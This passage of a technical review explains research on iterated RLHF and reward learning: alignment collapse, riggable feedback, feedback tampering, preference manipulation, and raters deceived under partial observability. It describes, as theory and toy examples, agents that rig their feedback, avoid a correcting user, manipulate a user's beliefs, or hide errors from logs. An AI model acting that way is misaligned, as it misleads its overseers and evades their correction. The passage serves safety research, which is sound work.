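There is also no proof that repeated retraining converges. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues consider a reward model that would stay the same if developers trained a policy against it and then retrained it on that policy's outputs. A theorem from "performative prediction", which studies predictions that alter what they predict, guarantees quick convergence to such a model under certain conditions. Reinforcement learning generally violates one of these conditions, which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only slightly.

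### How a policy affects the next reward model

The policy generates the outputs used to train the next reward model, so it has some influence over its future scores. Ordinary RLHF ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) work out what problems this causes.

The policy has parameters $\theta$ and the reward model has parameters $\phi$. Policy training maximises $J(\theta,\phi)$, the average score minus the KL penalty. Reward model training finds the $\phi$ with the lowest average loss on the policy's current outputs. Those outputs depend on $\theta$, so the best $\phi$ does too, and it is written $\phi^*(\theta)$ in the paper. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player (here the policy) moves first and the other (the reward model) responds.

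Once the reward model has responded, the policy's objective is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. Changing $\theta$ affects it by two routes, which the chain rule separates:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term, the only one standard algorithms use, is the effect of changing the policy while the reward model stays fixed. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, is the effect that comes through retraining the reward model. A change in the policy alters the training set, which alters the reward model and therefore its scores.

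To calculate it, they need to know how far one output pulls the reward model. At the fitted $\phi^*$ the slope of the total loss is zero. Putting slightly more weight on output $y$ tilts the loss, and $\phi$ has to move until the slope is zero again. The size and direction of that move are

$$I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that output, $\nabla_\phi\ell$ is its gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Statisticians call $I$ an influence function. When the policy makes an output more likely, it moves the reward model in the direction of that output's influence.

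What remains is whether the move raises or lowers the policy's scores. Let $\bar g$ be the average of $\nabla_\phi r$ over the policy's outputs, which is the direction in which changing the reward model would raise the policy's average score fastest. The inner product of $\bar g$ and $I(x,y)$ then measures how much the policy's scores would rise after retraining on slightly more of output $y$. Adding it to the ordinary score gives the effective reward:

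$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

A policy trained on $\tilde r$ takes the next reward model into account. One trained on $r$ alone is, in the paper's word, myopic.

#### The squared-error case

The steering term is easier to read in a simple case. Suppose the rater gives each output its true value $U(x,y)$, and the reward model minimises $\frac12(r-U)^2$. The gradient of that loss is $(r-U)\nabla_\phi r$. Gauthier and colleagues then make some simplifications. They replace $H$ with the identity matrix, because inverting it is impractical for large models, they consider only an output's effect on its own score, and they use the reward model's current parameters. The steering term becomes

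$$-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

The correction is negative for an output that the reward model overrates and positive for one it underrates. The squared gradient norm measures how easily training on the output would change its score. A high score therefore counts for less if the next round of ratings would quickly lower it. Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds this correction, multiplied by a constant $\gamma$, to the policy's objective.

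The formula needs $U$, which developers don't have for new outputs. The paper's second version of FPO, called lookahead, estimates the correction from two successive versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered an output's score, the reward model had probably been overrating outputs of that kind, and the drop in score serves as the penalty. Real reward models learn from pairs of answers rather than numerical values. For that case, the paper derives matching formulas that replace $r-U$ with the reward model's overconfidence in one answer over another.

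The simplified correction pulls towards the truth because it contains $U$, but the exact term rewards any output that would raise the policy's scores after retraining, whether or not those scores are deserved. A learner that fully accounted for its influence could therefore have reason to misuse it. Research on agents that manipulate their feedback addresses this danger directly.

### Alignment collapse

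Gauthier and colleagues define alignment collapse as what happens when a myopic policy fails to reach the solution a foresighted one would. They describe a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces the same errors.

It isn't obvious why ratings that are always correct would reinforce an error. A more convincing explanation, given in an appendix, is that the new ratings correct the overrated region, but by then the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is wrong. A reward model that is too simple to be right everywhere, or that no longer trains on its old data, may also undo one correction while making the next. This is an inference from the paper's experiments, but it would explain the pattern in them.

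In the simplest experiment, a policy outputs 50 numbers. Only the first three matter to the simulated rater, whose approval peaks sharply when each equals 2. The reward model can only compute a weighted sum, so it can represent a preference for larger numbers but not for a value of exactly 2. Standard training pushed up the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true utility fell while the predicted reward stayed high. FPO ended close to the ideal point.

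In a second experiment, the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, and the outputs were lists of ten numbers. In each of the 4,000 training rounds, the reward model trained on the 50 most recent outputs, five of which were new. Across five seeds, the standard policy improved at first and then drifted away from the best point, while FPO reached it.

Changing one part of this set-up at a time shows when collapse happens:

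- With two layers of 256 units instead of 32, standard training largely avoided it.
- Keeping the last 500 outputs instead of the last 50 did not reliably prevent it.
- Keeping every output since the start let standard training approach the best point, even with the small network.

Collapse is therefore not inevitable when a policy ignores its influence on the reward model. In these tests, it was likely when the reward model was too small to represent what the rater wanted. Developers could mostly avoid it by using a larger reward model or never discarding data, both of which are simpler than FPO.

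The experiments are also generous to FPO, because they use the version of the correction that contains $U$. If $c$ stands for $\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$, the corrected reward is

$$r - c\,(r-U) = (1-c)\,r + c\,U$$

which is a mixture of the reward model's score and the truth. In the 50-number experiment, the published settings make $c$ equal to 1.2 at the ideal point. There the policy's reward is 1.2 times the true utility minus 0.2 times the reward model's score, so it is hardly surprising that the policy settles nearby. A fairer control would have given the standard policy the same access to $U$ without the steering formula.

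The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 moments during the neural-network experiment, and it was false every time. In most of those checks, the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the full matrix $H$, so the practical method may work even when the theory behind it does not hold.

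### A test on a small language model

In the paper's last experiment, the policy is Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, it writes eight short answers to one prompt and then trains on the one that scores highest. Standard training uses the reward model's score alone, while FPO adds its correction. The reward model is an existing one, and only its final layer can change. The experiment took about ten hours, mostly on a laptop.

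Gauthier and colleagues then asked the trained policies all 817 TruthfulQA questions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, picked the better answer in each pair without being told which policy wrote each answer.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the simulated rater, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

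Lookahead is the version that developers could use, but its lead is small. It won on 30% of questions, lost on 25%, and tied on the rest. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.029; a two-sided test would give 0.057. These p-values account for chance in which questions were sampled but not for differences between training runs, and the experiment used a single seed.

The lookahead estimate worked as intended, agreeing with the simulated rater about 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overconfident in an answer. All the policies scored about the same on a general knowledge test, so FPO did not trade ability for truthfulness.

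The first result is clearer but harder to interpret because of how the paper defines the truth. The simulated rater is a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, and the value of an answer is how predictable its words are under that model. The policy started as the same model, so access to this rater pushes an FPO policy to keep writing text that was likely under the starting model, much as a KL penalty would. It may have scored higher on truthfulness because it had changed less. A comparison with the untrained model would help settle this, but the paper compares only the trained policies with one another. The results therefore show that standard training did worse than FPO, but not whether it made the model worse than before.

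Some of the wins may also be due to caution. The judge had instructions to punish confident false statements, and the FPO policy with access to the rater sometimes declined to answer harmless questions, such as what percentage of the brain people use.

### Why one study finds improvement and the other collapse

The two papers seem to disagree about whether retraining works, but they ran it under very different conditions.

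| | Wolf and colleagues, most robust set-up | Gauthier and colleagues, neural-network experiment | Gauthier and colleagues, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Ratings used in each round | All so far | Latest 50 | The new comparison |
| Policy at the start of a round | Back to the original | Carries on | Carries on |
| Reward model at the start of a round | Back to the same checkpoint | Carries on | Carries on |
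| What the reward model can change | A network of 70 or 160 million parameters | Two layers of 32 units | Its final layer |
| Standard for success | The first round | The best possible point | Policies trained with FPO |

Both papers found that keeping old ratings helps. Pooling every round's ratings gave the best results in one, and keeping the full history nearly removed the collapse in the other. Meta's team did the same for Llama 3. But discarding old ratings is not enough to cause a collapse. In the four-round experiment, a reward model trained only on the latest ratings still did better than in the first round, as long as the policy restarted.

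Restarting probably explains much of the difference, although neither paper tests this across both set-ups. A policy that returns to its original parameters cannot build up small exploits over many rounds, and its outputs stay closer to text that the reward model has seen. The best evidence is from the four-round experiment, where policies that continued from the previous round, as all of Gauthier and colleagues' policies do, ended up with gold scores at or below zero. The two papers give different explanations, one a narrowing range of answers and the other a moving blind spot, and both could contribute.

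Capacity is harder to compare. Retraining improved a reward model with 70 million parameters even though the gold model had 7 billion. The size of the reward model relative to the rater may matter less than whether it can represent the rater's preferences on the outputs the policy produces. The weighted sum in the 50-number experiment could not do that, however many ratings it received. Larger reward models did better in both papers, as they had in 2022.

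The papers disagree partly because they apply different standards. A policy can improve on its first round and still stop well short of the best possible result, and the four-round experiment found a small, lasting gap of this kind. Both papers offer developers much the same advice, which is to keep the old ratings, use a reward model with spare capacity, and be ready to return to an earlier policy.

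### When the rater is wrong as well

None of this advice deals with mistaken raters. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A simulation in which the gold model defines the truth would record that trick as a success.

The gold models may even have such errors themselves. The 2022 gold model came from a project that trained its reward models on people's comparisons, so it will reflect some of those people's habits. If they liked confident answers too much, a policy that became more confident would score higher on the gold model, and the researchers would count that as a real improvement.

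FPO also fails to correct for the raters' own mistakes, as the squared-error formula shows. With real raters, developers would have to replace $U$ with the raters' approval, so the correction disappears once the reward model has learned the raters' mistakes perfectly, however large those mistakes are. In the invented example, the raters and the retrained reward model both give the polished arguments 0.78, so the correction is zero. A correction based on the arguments' true accuracy of 0.40 would have been $-0.38$ times the squared gradient norm.

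## When a learner can influence the feedback that sets its reward

In the simulations, a policy could affect which outputs its rater saw but not the rater's standards. Human raters are easier to sway. A learner that can affect what its raters say can raise its score without doing a better job, by getting them to give feedback that sets it an easier goal.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out which ways of learning a reward let an agent influence the feedback that sets it. Their agent learns its reward function and tries to maximise it during the same run. RLHF usually does these in separate steps, so the results don't apply to it directly.

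### Influenceable and riggable learning

The agent takes actions and receives observations, and the complete record of a run is its history, $h$. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A reward-learning process is any rule that gives the probability $P(R\mid h)$ of each candidate reward function after history $h$. Asking a person is one such process. The definition also covers an agent that writes down its own goal and then follows it, as *Learning and manipulating learning*, the post that introduced the paper, points out.

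The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected value:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

The history records what happened and also determines which reward function scores it. The agent's actions therefore affect $V$ through both the events and the choice of reward function, and the problem comes from the agent's influence on that choice.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if feedback only reveals facts that the agent's actions did not create. Formally, there must be a rule $P(R\mid\mu)$ that assigns reward functions to environments $\mu$, such that

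$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift the reward function it expects to learn. The average

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy, from any point in the run onwards. This resembles a rule of ordinary probability: nobody can plan to gather evidence that will, on average, move their beliefs in a chosen direction. If some policy does shift the average, the process is *riggable*.

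#### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker's reward function, $R_B$, gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's, $R_D$, gives 1, because the example assumes that it is easier to succeed in banking. The learning rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about its parents change.

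Suppose the parents always agree and are equally likely to favour either career. Whichever parent the child asks, it learns $R_B$ half the time and $R_D$ half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. This process is uninfluenceable because the parents' view is settled before the child asks, and asking only reveals it.

Suppose instead that the parents answer independently, so that each of the four combinations of answers has a probability of 25%. Each parent still says "banker" half the time, so the average reward function is $\tfrac12 R_B+\tfrac12 R_D$ and the child still expects 5.5 from asking either one. The process is unriggable but influenceable. To prove that it is influenceable, let $q$ be the probability that banking is the right career in a family where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother may be in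 this family or in one where both parents say "banker". It becomes certain of $R_B$ in both cases, which is consistent only if banking is right in both, so $q=1$. A child who hears "doctor" from its father becomes certain of $R_D$, and the same reasoning gives $q=0$. The right career in that family therefore can't be a fact fixed in advance, and the child's choice of which parent to ask decides it.

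Finally, suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother gives $R_B$ and a reward of 10, while asking the father gives $R_D$ and a reward of 1. The expected reward function depends on whom the child asks, so the process is riggable. Because the child already knows both answers, it learns nothing by asking and is only choosing its own goal.

#### Losing at chess on purpose

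Unriggability fixes only an average, so an agent can still defeat the purpose of the feedback without changing that average. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should earn 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins.

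The chance of learning "white should win" is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its point by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An agent that wins half its games when it plays to win, and can lose almost all of them on purpose, would nearly double its reward by making the swap.

#### How the two properties are related

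Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse almost holds. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of possible environments, that gives each history the same expected reward function. For the independent parents, the construction needs some odd goals, such as $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ in a family where both say "banker". The two processes give the same expected rewards, so the same behaviour is best under both. Some uninfluenceable process would therefore also lead the chess agent to throw its games, so even an uninfluenceable process is not guaranteed to set a sensible goal.

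A reader's comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a simpler example, in which designers permanently fix a reward function that counts how often the agent's teacher smiles. The agent cannot change that function, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent would gain by drugging the teacher. Uninfluenceability protects the choice of reward function but doesn't protect the people whose reactions the function measures.

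### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. For example, the child who knows that its parents disagree might ask the mother even if doing so loses it one point whichever career it ends up with.

| Choice | Value to a banker | Value to a doctor | Career the child learns | Reward it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
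| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father earns one point more than asking the mother, whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. But asking the father makes the child a doctor, with a reward of 1, and asking the mother makes the child a banker, with a reward of 9. A child who maximises expected reward therefore asks the mother and is certain to lose that point.

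Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of reward. For every riggable process, some replacement of the candidate reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss, even though the learning rule keeps its structure. So a riggable learner won't always sacrifice reward this way, but the structure of its learning rule can't rule it out.

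### Judging by what people would have said

The paper's remedy is to base the reward on the feedback the agent would have received under a fixed default policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. The agent cannot influence a function that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own. The third possibility is to tell the agent to maximise the function someone *would have written* in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note carries no information about what would have been there.

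With $\pi_0$ as the default policy, the construction is

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

In theory, this makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. It depends on designers choosing a default policy that produces trustworthy feedback, and on the agent being able to predict that feedback. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent can make this prediction only if people respond in stable ways that it can learn and that are the same in the real run and the imagined one. They also warn that the agent may ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it under the default policy.

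Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one in a small grid. The agent starts between a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It can ask either parent which career is correct. The father is one step away and the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks one of them, its reward function is an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career.

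| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner's best policy | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either equally likely | Ask the father, follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

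When the ordinary learner knows that the parents disagree, it makes a pointless trip to the mother, because its rule makes banking certain only after she answers, however predictable her answer is. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, because an answer would replace a mixture that gives half the banker's reward with a goal that gives only 1. When the parents' answers are independent, the failure is less obvious. The learner asks the father because he is closer, and half the time his answer contradicts the mother's.

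The team trained each agent 1,000 times, but the problem had only 36 possible states, and the team's own choice of default determined which answer counted as correct. The results illustrate the theory but can't show how often a learner would act this way with real people.

### Tampering with the feedback

Everitt and colleagues study the same danger under the name *feedback tampering*, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as "influencing users that train a learned reward model". They distinguish it from gaming, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward without interfering with the process that produces it. The filler in the invented example was gaming because it scored well without affecting any rater.

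The main example is another grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the reward function directly by stepping on certain tiles. The best policy depends on how the agent treats future changes to its reward function.

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
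|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive, whatever function is then in force | Makes both payments positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its current reward function, taking into account that a correction would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, planning as if no correction will come | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
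| The user's intended reward, with the correction as evidence of it | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The agent that plans as if no correction will come is safe because it gains nothing by preventing a correction it doesn't take into account. Everitt and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function depends only on the state of the world and doesn't itself affect the world. The second condition could fail if, for example, other parties could read an agent's reward function and cooperated only with agents whose goals they liked.

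The agent that treats corrections as evidence has the advantage that it can prepare for them. But its designers have to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if they assume the feedback is sensible, the agent will misread feedback it has corrupted. It might also interrogate the user by force if the information were valuable enough.

### When the feedback changes the person

The mother supplies the right answer in the child's problem, and the user supplies it in the diamond grid. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider cases where it's unclear whose judgement should count. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

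Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

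Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states and a change that can't be undone. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, the change is worthwhile when the planning horizon is long enough.

A short horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait earns its reward within a single step, because users click before they are disappointed. A system with a longer horizon would also account for the loss of users' trust. The team points out that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

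Freezing the reward function at the start doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he gave his ratings, a system trained on them will act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues observe that periodic retraining may not help, since Bob would ask for more of the same if consulted again. Iterated RLHF relies on fresh ratings to expose mistakes, but Bob's new ratings would confirm the original mistake.

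The team compared eight objectives for such cases. Each could either lead to influence that seems objectionable or be so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. Under the strictest, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about prefers it to no action. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to change people, and that can't be distinguished from manipulation by the mathematics alone. The team showed that the equations for Bob's case also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. These are toy examples with known reward functions, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

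### How much of this applies to RLHF

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". Iterated RLHF probably fits that description, since people's ratings keep changing the reward model and depend partly on what the policy produces. But an agent can exploit a riggable process in the ways they describe only if it optimises across changes to its reward.

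Ordinary RLHF does not train a policy to influence its future feedback, because no output earns extra reward for making later ratings more generous. The policy is in roughly the position of the diamond-grid agent that plans as if no correction will come. This is only an analogy, because Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that learn while deployed and left training in separate phases to later work. If the analogy holds, training gives the policy no incentive to avoid raters or to give up reward now for an easier goal later.

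This argument covers only what the training objective rewards. Everitt and colleagues set aside models that acquire their own aims during training. Such a model might plan around the next update to serve those aims, even though the objective did not reward it for doing so.

A model can influence a single rating without planning, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their beliefs. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to an objective that scores everything from the person's final state of mind. Under that objective, changing the person's state of mind can be rewarded in a single step, because the person gives a rating only after the change. They list flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information among the ways to win an annotator's choice. If the model produces such an answer by chance and the rater approves, training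 will reinforce it.

A learning process can meet the definition of uninfluenceable and still have this problem, because preventing a policy from changing its raters does not help if they were easy to fool from the start. If raters' habits never change, their approval of each kind of answer is a fixed fact that ratings only reveal. In the invented example, a reward model that learned those habits perfectly would have learned in an uninfluenceable way, and the raters would still pass 70% of the polished but wrong answers.

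Some departures from the standard set-up make the theory more applicable. If the reward covers a whole conversation, training can reward an early message for its effect on the user later in that conversation, as with Bob. Developers who keep whichever version of a model gets the best ratings could also favour versions that have made users more generous, even if no policy update rewarded this. Training a policy to anticipate its next reward model would remove the separation altogether.

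### Corrective and manipulative foresight

Gauthier and colleagues propose training of that last kind, and in their experiments foresight corrected errors. In the career and diamond examples, foresight led agents to seek convenient feedback or avoid correction. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the labels (the ratings used to retrain the reward model).

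To see this, suppose the reward model is flexible enough to fit every label exactly. After retraining, each output that the policy produces scores its label $L$. A policy that takes retraining into account therefore maximises

$$F(\theta)=\text{average of }L(x,y)\text{ over the policy's outputs}-\text{KL penalty}$$

In the 2026 game model, $L(x,y)$ is the true value $U(x,y)$. The policy can't change this value, so it does best by producing outputs that really are good.

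A human rater's label may also depend on the rater's state, $s$, which includes how much the rater has come to trust a certain style. If exposure to the policy changes $s$, the label becomes $L(x,y,s(\theta))$. The policy can then raise $F$ by improving its outputs or by changing $s$, and $F$ does not distinguish between the two.

The foresight correction has the same sign as the label minus the score. For the polished arguments from the invented example, which score 0.78, the correction is therefore positive if the label is above 0.78.

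| What the labels record | Label | Label minus score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.40 | −0.38 |
| Approval from the raters as they are | 0.78 | 0 |
| Approval from raters who have come to trust the style | 0.90 | +0.12 |

If the arguments gradually make raters more trusting, a formula meant to discourage overrated outputs rewards the policy for producing them.

The lookahead version could not easily distinguish an underrated output from one whose raters had become easier to please, because the score would rise after retraining in both cases. The paper's language-model experiment could not have revealed this problem, because a frozen model supplied the labels.

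Truthful labels also have to be hard to avoid. The rock-collecting agent had a truthful user but walked around them, whereas the game model trains its reward model on whatever the policy produces. Developers who want foresight to correct errors therefore need labels that the policy can't influence or avoid.

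## Raters who see only part of what the model did

If raters can't see everything a policy did, it can get approval it doesn't deserve without changing the raters. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object is one example. Software agents create many more such cases because they run commands and read web pages that the user never looks at. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in such cases.

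### Rating what probably happened

In their model, the policy produces a run $s$, the full sequence of events. The rater sees only an observation $o = O(s)$, such as a log file, and several runs may produce the same log. The rater therefore forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$, the probability of each run given that log, and values the log at the average value of those runs, weighted by these probabilities. When comparing two logs, the rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages as the scores.

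Ordinary RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns the following value for each run, apart from an added constant that makes no difference to training:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

Here $G(s')$ is the true value of run $s'$. In the terms used earlier, $G$ is the true reward and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the human reward. Policy training maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's runs, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, while the developers want a high average of $G$, written $J(\pi)$. The reward model predicts the rater perfectly, so all the remaining error comes from the rater.

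Lang and colleagues assume that raters know what they want, hold consistent probabilities and can average over them. They call this optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad as those in their model. They also leave out agents that report on their own work, which would give a policy a more direct way to mislead raters.

### Inflation and overjustification

A rater can overrate a run or underrate it. Two quantities measure these errors:

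$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)) \qquad\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A policy's overestimation error $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and underestimation error $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are averages over its runs. Both failures are defined by comparing the policy with a reference policy, here one that is best by the true reward.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better partly because raters overrate it more.
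- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower $J$. It gives raters a fuller picture of its merits, but at a real cost.

Giving raters more information can do harm. The paper illustrates this problem, overjustification, with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Going through the work for the whole hour would leave the adviser better informed but the student without a plan.

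The main theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. If one policy is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$, and another is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, then the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so either overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with the lower $J$ is called overjustification.

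This accounting works whatever the reason for the rater's error, so it also fits the invented example of plain and polished answers. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, plain answers had an overestimation error of 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 and an underestimation error of 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. Polished answers had errors of 0.42 and 0.04. Training that moved the policy from plain to polished answers therefore produced both failures.

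### An installation that fails quietly

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with a command that discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log with either installation method.

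The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent loses 5 points when the log reports the failure and 6 when the agent hides it, because the user dislikes hidden failures. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5). A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure raises the rater's estimate by 2 points even though it lowers the true value by 1.

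| After installing the drivers | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training picks the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation because the policy's true value is half a point below the best policy's and the rater overrates it by 1.5 points on average.

If the rater thinks that more than five in six of these ambiguous logs conceal a failure, the rater scores them below an honest error message, and training leads the agent to log normally. Such suspicion would be justified, because an agent that always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors produces a drivers-only log only when it has failed. Lang and colleagues show that the agent's behavior looks as good as it is if the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly. This suggests that telling raters about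 a trick could help.

But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Suppose also that the rater thinks a failure is hidden in 90% of ambiguous logs.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

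Training now selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than a log that might conceal one. This overjustification loses 3.5 points. Making the rater more trusting wouldn't fix it. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, the agent should stop, but a rater with any fixed level of suspicion will prefer an agent that hides errors, because stopping always leaves an ambiguous log and hiding errors leaves one only when the installation fails.

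In a second example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and using a long "verbose" log that proves success subtracts 1 more. If NumPy installs successfully half the time, the agent should try it with the default log. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means success gives doing nothing 4.5 points, so training picks an agent that never tries. If the rater is only 10% sure, training picks an agent that uses the verbose log.

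### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows what must have gone wrong if the best-looking policy differs from the best one, but not that the two do differ. The installation examples show that they can differ under the model's assumptions. Together, the theorem and examples establish that when hiding an error looks better than reporting it, optimising for the rater's approval creates an incentive to hide it, even with unlimited comparisons.

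These examples don't show how large the effect is in trained models. Hiding errors lowered true value by half a point in one example and overjustification lowered it by 3.5 in another because the researchers chose those payoffs. If the user minded hidden failures no more than open ones, hiding them would not lower true value. Real training starts from a model that may never try hiding errors, usually includes a KL penalty that $J_{\text{obs}}$ leaves out, and stops before it reaches an optimum. Each of these differences could weaken the effect, and real raters' other mistakes could strengthen it.

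The paper's experiments do not fill this gap. A simulated rater compared the few possible runs, the reward model was a list with one number per state, and the program computed the best policy exactly. The switch from hiding errors to normal logging came where the theory predicted in every setting tested, but for NumPy the predictions failed in four settings. This checks the algebra, but evidence about the size of the effect would have to come from tests with real raters and language models.

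The word "deceptive" in the paper's definition describes the effect on raters and implies nothing about what the policy intends.

### Recovering the true reward when beliefs are known

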